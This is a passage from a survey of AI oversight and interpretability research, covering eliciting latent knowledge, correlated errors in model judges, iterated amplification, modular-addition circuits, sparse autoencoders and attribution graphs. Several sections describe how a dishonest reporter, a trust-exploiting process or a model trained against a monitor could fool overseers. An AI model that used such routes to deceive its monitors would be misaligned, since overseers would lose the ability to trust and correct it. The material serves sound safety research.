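Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned the argument into theorems. They call an answer honest if the AI considers it the most probable one, and they study AI systems that do as well as possible on the training objective. If the evaluator makes mistakes that the system can learn to predict, every such system simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may produce either an honest system or one that simulates the evaluator.

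The second theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It assumes that the training method doesn't favour any system over others that perform equally well in training, and it doesn't establish how often training would produce a simulator. The theorem doesn't apply to methods that favour honest systems for some other reason, such as a well-chosen penalty or feedback based on activations. Friedl and colleagues also assume that people and the AI use the same variables, so their framework doesn't cover models with concepts that people lack.

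Experiments suggest that real networks don't always copy their supervisors' mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) repeated an earlier experiment in which a large "student" model learns from the answers of a smaller supervisor, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The supervisors' average accuracy was 79.2%, and training raised the students' average from 75.1% to 82.5%.

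The supervisor got some test questions wrong that the student would have got right if trained on correct answers. The students trained by the supervisor answered 71.9% of these correctly, whereas a perfect simulator of the supervisor would have answered none correctly. The first theorem doesn't apply here, because these students did not fit their training data as well as possible. The result suggests that honest reporting may be easier in practice than in the worst case. However, language models learn a great deal about what people believe from their training text, so human errors may be much easier for them to imitate than a small network's errors.

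In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) told a model how unreliable its feedback was. The model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right, and training rewarded it for agreeing with wrong answers, sometimes more than for correcting them. Each prompt contained a label for how easily the evaluator was swayed. After training, the team used a label the model had never seen, for an evaluator who could not be swayed. False agreement averaged 21.6%, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels.

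The method failed in three of nine training runs, and Harris and colleagues present it as a proof of concept. The experiment also used one-digit sums, which people can check, so it doesn't show what happens with facts that no evaluator can see. For those facts, the model would have to learn what "an evaluator who can't be fooled" means from cases that people can already check.

### Ascription universality

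Christiano had earlier proposed a more demanding standard for the overseer. In *Towards formalizing universality*, he defines ascription universality, which is meant to capture the idea that a question-answering system is better informed than any particular simpler computation.

Take some computation, such as the vault's predictor, and consider every belief that one could reasonably ascribe to it. Let $A$ be the overseer's answer to a question $X$ after it has examined the computation, and let $B$ be the computation's own supposed belief about $X$. Roughly, the overseer is universal if

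$$P(X \mid A, B) = P(X \mid A)$$

for every such question and every simpler computation. Once we have heard from the overseer, finding out what the computation "thinks" gives us no reason to change our minds. The definition covers all reasonable ways of ascribing beliefs, so it doesn't depend on a theory of which internal states are really beliefs.

A universal overseer would solve the informed oversight problem, which is that an AI may have information about its own plan that the overseer lacks. A plan can trick the overseer only by relying on such information. In the vault example, if the predictor had the information that the diamond was fake, the overseer would have it too and would reject the plan.

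Christiano hopes to let an overseer know everything that a more capable model knows by building up capability in stages, a proposal called iterated amplification. A person starts with a weak assistant model and answers hard questions by splitting them into parts and calling the assistant many times. Developers then train a new model to give the same answers as this team in a single step, and the new model becomes the assistant for the next round. In the idealized limit, which Christiano calls HCH, a person can consult any number of copies of a person who can do the same. According to *Towards formalizing universality*, the safety of iterated amplification depends largely on whether HCH is ascription universal.

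At each stage, the team only has to oversee a model slightly better than its own assistant, and a thousand calls to the assistant may together provide more knowledge than the new model has. The team also doesn't have to follow all of the new model's reasoning. If a process has produced true statements a thousand times, the team can treat its next statement as good evidence without knowing how the process works.

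This breaks down if the process gives true answers only to earn trust that it will later exploit. Its record would be perfect, and the team could discover the plan only by understanding the process's internals. The staged approach also assumes that small questions can cover everything a network learns. Christiano and colleagues later argued that amplification would not by itself solve the vault problem, even if its other difficulties were solved, because gradient descent may produce knowledge that no feasible chain of explanations reaches.

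Errors can also accumulate. If each stage had a 1% chance of missing something important, 20 stages would have about an 18% chance of missing something. Repeated calls to the same model can catch random slips, but they won't catch a mistake the model makes every time.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Researchers have measured shared mistakes mainly by using models as judges. If judges are right more often than not and make their mistakes independently, the majority of a large panel is almost always right. If their mistakes have an average correlation of $\rho$, then $k$ judges provide about as much information as

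$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. However many judges one adds, this number cannot exceed $1/\rho$.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge 1,000 pairs of sentences. For each pair, they had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, which makes the nine worth about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% for independent judges of the same quality. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When the judges were unanimous, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

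Hard questions explained little of the shortfall. Better methods of weighting the judges recovered at most 11% of it, even with access to the correct answers. Human annotators also share mistakes, but to a lesser extent, and their effective number was 5.8. Two similar datasets gave the same pattern. But some of the "mistakes" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, because Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed.

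A panel can also do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was correct on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was correct on 90.5%. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Better models seem to share more of their mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. One set had 71 models and three wrong options per question. When two of these models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Agreement was higher for pairs of accurate models, even after the team accounted for whether the models had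 the same developer.

Goel and colleagues found the same trend in 130 models, using a measure that corrects for accuracy. If two models would agree on a fraction $c_{\text{exp}}$ of questions by chance, given how accurate they are, and in fact agree on $c_{\text{obs}}$, their similarity is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

On yes-or-no questions, for example, two models with 90% accuracy would agree 82% of the time by chance. If they agree 91% of the time, $\kappa$ is 0.5. (The full measure also uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option.)

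In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked three newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, to pick the better response in each of 400 pairs. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56 and coincided 7.7 times as often as independent errors would. By the formula, the three models are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges, and even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to fewer than two.

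Wrong labels could account for much of this correlation. If the reference answer is wrong and all three judges are right, the study counts three shared errors. If 4% of the labels were wrong and the judges' real mistakes were independent, judges with 92% measured accuracy would still have an error correlation above 0.4. Hossain and colleagues checked the effect of label noise and found it small, but their figures are for a panel of weaker judges, whose many real mistakes would hide the effect. To find out how much of the correlation comes from wrong labels, someone would have to recheck the labels on the pairs where all three judges disagree with the reference.

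Judges favour models that resemble them, which may be the most relevant finding for an overseer. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade 39 others' answers to 8,707 questions without seeing the correct answers. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test. Among models of equal accuracy, those more similar to the judge got higher grades, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 depending on the judge. This doesn't prove that similarity causes the higher grades, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar without also changing its abilities.

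### Why similarity might still help

These studies all tested models on questions and responses. None measured whether two models make the same mistakes when they describe activations, so the evidence is indirect for overseers that examine a model's internals.

Similarity may also help an overseer read a model's activations. A copy of the model already responds to each direction in the activations as the original does, whereas an unrelated model has to learn what the directions mean. In some experiments, models have described their own features better than outsiders could. Kim and colleagues mention evidence that different models represent text in similar ways and suggest that this may explain their shared errors. If so, an overseer that represents text as the model does would find the model easier to read but would also be more likely to miss its mistakes.

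Whether a copy of the model checks a description better than an unrelated model does probably depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose a model has one internal state for both harmful requests and requests that look like safety tests, because the two nearly always occurred together in its training. A copy might label this state "harmful request", and a second copy would give it the same label, since neither separates the two ideas. A model with different training might detect that the state is also active for harmless test questions. But an unrelated model might misread many ordinary states that a copy would read correctly.

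It therefore seems sensible to have a closely related model propose descriptions and something less similar test them, provided the tester is good enough at the task. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open-weight ones, but the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time. A panel of both kinds was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, yet its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies. On a second dataset, about the safety of responses, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

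### Who checks the overseer

If one model describes another and a third checks the description, someone still has to check the third. Adding a fourth model only postpones the problem. If the errors of any two checkers have a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of checkers is no more reliable than two independent ones. Iterated amplification tries to end the regress by starting with a stage simple enough for people to check, but this works only if each later stage preserves what the first one established.

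The regress can also end with a check whose result doesn't depend on any model's evaluation of the description. Researchers can use the description to predict the effect of changing an activation, then make the change and run the network to see whether the prediction was right. Other tests check whether a second network can rebuild the activation from the description alone, or whether an auditor finds a secret that researchers planted in a model.

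Answers from trusted people can serve the same purpose. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of these answers to estimate how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share. But Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no statistical correction can reduce the number of correct labels needed by more than half. This limit applies to an overseer built from copies of the model. An evaluation that needs 1,000 labels without such an overseer would still need at least 500 with one.

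A check is independent of the overseer only if someone fixes its prediction in advance. Otherwise the overseer can reinterpret a vague description to fit the result. The check must also include cases that would fool the overseer, because a human simulator passes every test that uses only easy cases. It should not be used in training, since a model trained against an internal monitor may learn to produce activations that the monitor misreads.

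In the vault example, one could look for the state that represents the missing diamond and change it without changing the predicted video. The direct translator's answer should then change, while the human simulator's should stay the same because it depends only on the actions and the video. This test uses information from inside the network, so the theorem about training methods that judge a system only by its answers doesn't apply to it.

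Christiano and colleagues also considered penalizing reporters that rely on results the predictor computes late, such as the finished video. Their counterexample is a thief who tampers with the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody will notice. The predictor may compute that people will see nothing wrong before it computes whether the theft happens. A dishonest reporter could read that earlier state and answer that the diamond is safe. It would avoid the penalty, and it might also pass the intervention test if changing the earlier state disturbed the later one.

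The intervention test also requires someone to find the right state. People can do this by staging thefts and recording which activations change. But they can only stage thefts they understand, and the predictor may represent a more sophisticated theft differently.

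## Small networks described in full and networks trained to be describable

If a network is small enough, people can check a description of it against every possible input, so they don't have to trust an overseer. Researchers have come close to complete descriptions of a few such networks. They have also tried to train larger networks to be easier to describe.

### Adding numbers by rotation

The best-known case is modular addition, or clock-face arithmetic. Modulo 113, for example, 100 + 30 is 17, because 130 is 17 more than 113. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on this task. It had four attention heads, 512 MLP neurons and about 227,000 weights, and its training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. From the trained weights, the team worked out that the network turns addition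 into rotation:

1. Let $w = 2\pi k/113$ for some whole number $k$. The network converts the input $a$ into a point on a circle, $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$, and does the same with $b$.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine the two points using $\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$ and the matching identity for the sine.
3. For every possible answer $c$, the output weights compute a score that is highest when $c$ is correct:

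$$\cos w(a+b-c) = \cos w(a+b)\cos wc + \sin w(a+b)\sin wc$$

4. The network does all this for five values of $k$ (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the scores.

In the example 100 + 30 with $k = 14$, each unit is a turn of about 44.6 degrees. The number 100 lies at 140.2 degrees and 30 at 258.1 degrees, not counting full circles. These angles add up to 398.2 degrees, the same direction as 38.2 degrees. The number 17 also lies at 38.2 degrees, so its score is $\cos 0 = 1$.

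One frequency isn't enough, because 25 lies at 35.0 degrees and scores 0.998. But 25 scores −0.99 at $k = 35$. If all five frequencies count equally, 17 totals 5 and 25 totals about 1.4.

In one test of this account, Nanda and colleagues checked how well the formula in step 3, with a fitted weight for each frequency, reproduced the network's output scores on all pairs. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) was 0.95, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas that approximate them, each using a single frequency. This raised the loss, a measure of error, by only 3% and didn't change the accuracy.

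The MLP's activations affect the output through ten main directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. In another test, the team removed these ten directions, and the loss rose from 0.00000024 to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 of random guessing. When they kept only these ten, the loss fell to half its original value.

That improvement means the description describes a slightly better network than the original, one without some leftover noise. The difference hardly matters for most purposes, but the description isn't completely faithful in the strict sense that Suzuki and Wang use.

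For a long time the network did well only on pairs from its training data, and then it improved quickly on other pairs, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. By tracking the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues found that the rotation algorithm began to form after about 1,400 passes through the data, but performance on new pairs jumped only after about 9,400. An overseer who watched only the test results would have missed about 8,000 passes of progress. However, the team knew which frequencies to track because they had already analysed the finished network, and they had no general way to predict when such a jump would come.

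### Later changes to the account

Nanda and colleagues wrote that they had fully reverse-engineered the algorithm. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that the earlier paper had shown what goes into the MLP and what comes out, but not how the neurons turn the input into the output.

By then Zhong and colleagues (2023) had also found a second algorithm, in transformers whose attention is fixed so that both inputs always get equal weight. They called the first algorithm the "clock" and the second the "pizza". A pizza network averages the two points on the circle. The average lies in the direction halfway between them, and the MLP doubles its angle to get the direction of $a+b$. The score for each answer is then

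$$\left|\cos \tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w(a+b-c)$$

The first factor is a weakness because when the two points are nearly opposite each other, their average is close to the centre of the circle, and all the scores at that frequency are close to zero.

Yip and colleagues worked out how the neurons double the angle, using networks that add modulo 59. Each neuron has its own phase $\phi$, and together the neurons approximate an integral:

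$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2} + \phi\right)\right] \cos(wc + 2\phi)\, d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos w(a+b-c)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each neuron contributes one rectangle under the curve, and adding up the rectangles estimates the area.

The clock formula fitted the output of their main pizza network better than the pizza formula did, with an $R^2$ of 0.98 against 0.86. They found that this was because most neurons also carry a weaker signal at twice their main frequency. This signal supports the right answer when the two points are nearly opposite, which makes up for the pizza algorithm's weakness there. Someone who looked only at the outputs would probably have concluded that the network was running the clock algorithm.

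The new account fits some networks better than others. The team trained 151 networks that differed only in their random seeds. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output, as the account requires. Only 54 of those 100 had roughly evenly spaced phases. A description of one network may need changes before it fits another, even when both have the same task and architecture.

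Later work on modular addition has kept the basic idea of rotation. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the different circuits share one abstract algorithm. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) proposes a theory of why training arrives at these frequencies from a random start.

### Causal scrubbing

These revisions raise the question of how to measure what an explanation leaves out. Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed a method called causal scrubbing in 2022. It replaces everything that should make no difference if the explanation is correct:

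- If the explanation treats a component as irrelevant, the tester replaces its activation with one from a random input.
- If a component supposedly holds some variable, the tester replaces its activation with one from another input for which that variable has the same value.

Suppose the proposed explanation is that the MLP's output depends only on the sum of the two inputs. The tester could run the network on 100 + 30 but take the MLP's activations from 60 + 70, which has the same sum. This swap should not change the scores in a pure clock network, but it would in a pure pizza network, where the scores also depend on the difference between the inputs.

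The result is often given as the share of the model's performance that survives:

$$\frac{L_{\text{guess}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{guess}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

Here $L$ is the loss of random guessing, the scrubbed model or the original model. A high score can hide a large gap between the scrubbed and original losses. For the modular addition network, a scrubbed loss of 0.05 would count as 99% recovered, even though it is about 200,000 times the original loss. The score also averages over inputs, so it can hide rare failures.

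### Compact proofs

A stricter test assumes the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations to prove lower bounds on a network's accuracy. Running the network on every input proves its exact accuracy without any understanding of how it works, but this takes a long time. A good explanation should allow a much shorter proof that still guarantees high accuracy.

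One study examined 151 small transformers that read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The networks had one attention head and no MLP, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, and copies whatever it attends to. For example, if the input is 40, 39, 39, 39, about 53% of the attention goes to the 40.

There are about 16.8 million possible inputs. For the first shorter proof, the team showed that they only had to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. If the network is right on every such sequence built from an input, it is also right on that input. A still shorter proof uses the finding about attention to group all the numbers well below the largest, and assumes the worst case for them.

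| Proof | Calculations needed | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with up to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without using the fact that some components barely vary | 2 million | 34.9% |

The proofs in the last two rows take about the same amount of calculation, but knowing one more fact about the network doubles the guarantee. Across 102 proof strategies, Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs tended to rely on more understanding of the network, and that bounds were tighter when the explanation matched the network more closely.

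The method handled noise poorly. The part of the network that decides where to attend is a product of several matrices, and one simple pattern accounts for nearly all of it. But when the team simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the small errors would combine in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful. In the real network the errors mostly don't build up, and Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why. If they are right, a complete description of a deep network may have to include a lot of meaningless detail.

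Yip and colleagues used the same approach to derive bounds for an MLP. In their main network, the actual error of the integral approximation was 3% to 5%, but they could only prove upper bounds of 48% to 70%. They attribute the gap to their incomplete understanding of why the rectangles fit the curve so well.

Proofs can also help compare rival explanations. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai and colleagues extended the work on modular addition to other operations, such as combining two ways of shuffling a set of objects. They concluded that networks represent each shuffle as a matrix and multiply the matrices. Stander and colleagues repeated the setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and argued instead that the networks sort the shuffles into blocks called cosets. They also argued that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication fits this account equally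 well.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) turned the earlier work and a new explanation into proofs, and the new explanation gave tighter bounds with shorter proofs. Such proofs are better evidence than a plausible story, and comparing them offers a way to choose between explanations that pass the same tests. The comparison isn't decisive, because a loose bound may only mean that nobody has found a clever proof for that explanation.

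These proofs also require a precise definition of correct behaviour. That is easy to give for "output the largest number", but nobody has one for "don't deceive the user".

### Tiny networks that resist explanation

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) can't fully explain some networks that are far smaller than the modular addition transformer. ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection that Hilton presented in January 2026, contains recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 weights. ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks that read a list of numbers and output the position of the second largest.

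For ARC, explaining such a network means estimating its accuracy from its weights. ARC judges an estimate in two ways. Under its matching sampling principle, it compares the estimate with random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. Under surprise accounting, it measures in bits how surprising the network's success remains given the explanation, and adds one bit for each yes-or-no fact about the weights that the explanation relies on. ARC considers a network fully understood if this total is no larger than the number of bits of selection that training needed to produce the network.

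The smallest example has 10 weights and has to point to the smaller of two numbers. Its output depends on the inputs in a simple way within each of six wedge-shaped regions. ARC's explanation uses 14 bits for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 bits for four of the regions, and about 22 bits for a near-perfect balance between two coefficients in the other two regions. This near-balance also explains the network's error rate of about 1 in 13,000. The total of about 40 bits is plausibly what training had to select, so ARC counts this network as fully understood.

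ARC thinks it more or less understands a network with 32 weights, which takes three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. It has only partly explained the next network it studied closely, which has 432 weights, takes ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. Two of that network's 16 neurons keep track of the largest number so far. After 0.3, 1.2, 0.8 and 1.5, for example, one holds 1.2, the largest number before the latest, and the other holds 0.3, the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. Three more neurons compare the latest number with a maximum, which for two of them leaves out one earlier number. This is useful because if leaving out a number lowers the maximum, that number was the largest, and the new maximum is the second largest.

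ARC used this idea to build by hand a network that is right 99% of the time. But the handmade network has 22 neurons, and ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons to it. Most of the other 11 neurons have many strong connections, and the approximations in the analysis get worse as the neurons get more complex. ARC did not understand the trained network well enough to estimate its accuracy as well as random sampling does. It has challenged other researchers to find a method that can, and says that matching sampling on most of its larger models would be a major breakthrough.

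So a network with 432 weights can be harder to explain than one with 227,000. A network's regularity seems to matter more than its size. But the standards for explanation also differ. Nobody has shown that the account of modular addition would pass ARC's test, and the loose bounds for the pizza networks suggest that it might not.

ARC argues that fully understanding these models is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding language models, which can easily do the same tasks. This seems right if the goal is to account for every error, but it is less clear that an overseer needs to do that. The partial explanation gives a rough idea of how the network could find the second-largest number, though it can't be used to predict which 4.7% of inputs the network will get wrong.

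### Transformers with few connections

The neurons that ARC could explain had few strong connections, which suggests training networks so that all their neurons are like that. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by forcing most of a transformer's weights to be zero throughout training. Then, for each of a set of simple tasks, they removed as much of the network as possible without spoiling its performance on that task.

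One task was to close quoted text in a computer program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. A person can follow every step of the circuit found for this task. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single from double ones. An attention head later uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and the second neuron's signal to copy its type.

On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary "dense" transformers with similar performance on general text. The circuits were also necessary for the task, because performance fell severely when the team disabled a circuit and left the rest of the network intact. The team could make a circuit as accurate as they liked by including more connections, so here too there is a trade-off between a short description and an exact one.

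*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines whether single weights can be explained. A weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each, so explaining it for one task may not explain it in general. The paper reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models nevertheless have individual explanations, far more than in dense models such as Pythia-70m. Weights that are zero need no explanation, but many nonzero weights still lack one, and explaining each weight would not by itself explain how they work together.

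At a given size, a sparser model is easier to interpret but worse at predicting text. Making the models larger improves this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Llama 3 8B has several hundred times as many weights. Sparse models are also inefficient because the chips used for AI work best with dense matrices.

The same team tried to use sparse models to explain existing dense ones. They trained a sparse model together with "bridges", linear maps that convert activations between the two models at each layer. The bridges work well enough that a mixture of sparse and dense layers can still predict text. In principle, an overseer could study a behaviour in the sparse model and use the bridges to find the matching activations in the dense one. But even if the mixture predicts well, the two models may not reach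 their answers in the same way.

### Building named concepts into a language model

Another approach is to give the model a list of concepts during training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-weight language model from the company Guide Labs. It is a diffusion model, which learns to fill in masked tokens instead of always predicting the next one.

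The team first needed labels. They extracted hundreds of millions of tags from millions of documents, merged them into over 33,000 concepts, and trained a second model to label more than a trillion tokens of text. They then added a concept module between the transformer and the final matrix that produces the scores for each token. The module rewrites the last activation as a sum of known concepts, an "unknown" part for information that the labels don't cover, and a residual. Schematically, the score for token $y$ is

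$$\ell_y = \sum_i a_i\,(c_i \cdot W_y) + u \cdot W_y + r \cdot W_y$$

where $a_i$ is the strength of concept $i$, $c_i$ is its direction, $u$ is the unknown part, $r$ is the residual and $W_y$ is the row of the final matrix for token $y$. Because the parts simply add up, anyone can calculate exactly how much each concept contributed to a token's score. They can also strengthen or weaken a concept and see how the text changes.

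This approach reduces performance much less than sparse weights do. The concept module contains 4% of the model's weights. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. That comparison doesn't separate the module's effect from the effect of less training, so the team also trained smaller models with and without the module. The module reduced their performance only slightly, and the reduction didn't grow across a thousandfold range of computation. The larger models also did better on the team's measures of interpretability. For example, they predicted concepts more accurately and relied less on the residual. These results are encouraging, but the model's developers produced them and chose the measures.

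The explanation is exact only for the last step. If the model writes a warning because the concept "fraud" is active, the formula gives the size of that concept's contribution. It doesn't explain how the transformer, which contains most of the weights, activated the concept. The labels could also be misleading. Training encourages each concept to match its label, but the number that represents a concept could also carry other information.

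The unknown part exists because no fixed list of concepts can cover everything in a text. It is a particular problem for detecting deception because a plan that nobody thought to label could pass through it. An overseer could at least measure how much an output depends on the unknown part and the residual, and be more suspicious of outputs that depend heavily on them. This would not help if a deceptive plan affected the output through ordinary concepts.

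### From small networks to large ones

The modular addition network shows that a procedure nobody designed can have a short description that people understand. The description is nearly complete behaviourally, mechanistically and semantically. So if large models can't be described, the reason isn't simply that they learned from data.

But modular addition is an unusually favourable case, because the network had a single task and used mathematics that people already knew. According to *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), exact analysis is harder even for other kinds of modular arithmetic, because not all of them have a neat algorithm to look for. Much of what a language model does, such as judging whether an apology sounds sincere, has no textbook formula. Nanda and colleagues also warned that their analysis took a lot of manual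 work and that larger models solve much harder problems with more and bigger circuits.

These cases also don't show that large models are impossible to describe. ARC's difficulties may be due to its strict standard or to methods that will improve, and a language model might use circuits as regular as those for modular addition in some of its computation. Sparse and concept-based training could also change what has to be described, if developers accept the drawbacks. Overseers of ordinary dense models still have to find the features and circuits after training.

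## Large models split into features and circuits

Labeling the neurons of an ordinary dense model one at a time mostly fails to describe it, because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. Researchers have therefore trained extra networks that split a model's activations into features, and have traced how those features affect one another. They now have millions of features from commercial models and step-by-step accounts of some of the models' answers. But the accounts all leave part of the computation unexplained, and the features can change when researchers retrain the extra networks.

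### Superposition

A common explanation for the muddled neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. An activation in Llama 3 8B has 4,096 numbers, so at most 4,096 directions can be at right angles to each other. Many more fit if they only have to be roughly at right angles. The features then interfere with each other, but this does little harm if few are active at once. For example, a sentence about Dallas usually won't activate features for enzymes or chess.

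Take a toy model whose activations have only two numbers. It has three features, and their directions are 120 degrees apart:

$$d_{\text{French}} = (1,\ 0), \qquad d_{\text{legal}} = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad d_{\text{verse}} = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

If a text is French with strength 2, its activation is (2, 0). We read off a feature by multiplying the activation by the feature's direction, entry by entry, and adding the results. This gives 2 for French, −1 for legal and −1 for verse. Replacing the negative numbers with zero gives the correct strengths.

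A French legal text with strengths 2 and 1 gives the activation (1.5, 0.87). The readings are 1.5, 0 and −1.5, so French reads as 1.5 instead of 2, and legal reads as 0 instead of 1. Superposition works only if features are rarely active together or the network can correct for these errors.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover the directions from the activations alone. Its encoder turns an activation $x$ into a sparse code $z$, a long list with one entry per feature and zeros almost everywhere. Its decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its entry in the code and adds up the results to get a reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, write this as

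$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The SAE learns the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$, and $\sigma$ is a simple function that sets most entries to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. In a common version, training minimizes

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

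The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total strength of the active features, and $\lambda$ sets how much sparsity matters compared with accuracy.

The readings in the toy model were already a simple encoder. For the activation (2, 0), the code is (2, 0, 0) and the reconstruction is perfect, so with $\lambda = 0.1$ the loss is 0.2. A code of (1.95, 0, 0) lowers the loss slightly, to 0.1975, which is why SAEs with this penalty tend to underestimate how strong features are. For the French legal text, the code is (1.5, 0, 0), the reconstruction is (1.5, 0) and the loss is 0.9. The true code, (2, 1, 0), would have a loss of 0.3, but this encoder doesn't produce it.

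With a real model, nobody knows the directions beforehand, so training starts from random ones and adjusts the encoder and decoder over millions of activations. Many recent SAEs replace the penalty with a rule called TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest entries of the code and sets the rest to zero. This removes the penalty's pressure to shrink the entries that are kept.

The loss doesn't measure whether a person can understand the features. Sparsity is a proxy for this, and it can fail. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a large enough dictionary could give every activation its own feature, which would reconstruct all the activations without explaining any of them.

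### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An SAE describes the state of a model at one layer but not how the model got there. A transcoder describes a step of the computation by using a sparse code to predict an MLP's output from its input. Jacob Dunefsky and colleagues, in *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* (2024), trained transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion weights and found that they did at least as well as SAEs on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability.

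Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. They used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Their largest version for Haiku had 30 million features. To explain the model's next token on a given prompt, they proceed as follows:

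1. Run the model on the prompt and record its activations and attention proportions.
2. Replace every MLP with the transcoder's features, and keep the recorded attention proportions fixed.
3. At each layer and position, add an error node that supplies whatever the transcoder got wrong. The replacement now gives exactly the same output as the model.
4. Calculate how much each feature contributes to each later one. Since the attention is fixed, these contributions simply add up. If $a_s$ is the activation of feature $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight from $s$ to $t$, the input to feature $t$ is

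$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

5. Draw the features as a graph and remove the parts that barely affect the output. The usual setting removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the explained behaviour.

The result is an attribution graph. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) presents one for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The Dallas features also promote "Austin" directly.

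A graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the features for saying a capital largely unchanged. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that Haiku represents the state as an intermediate step.

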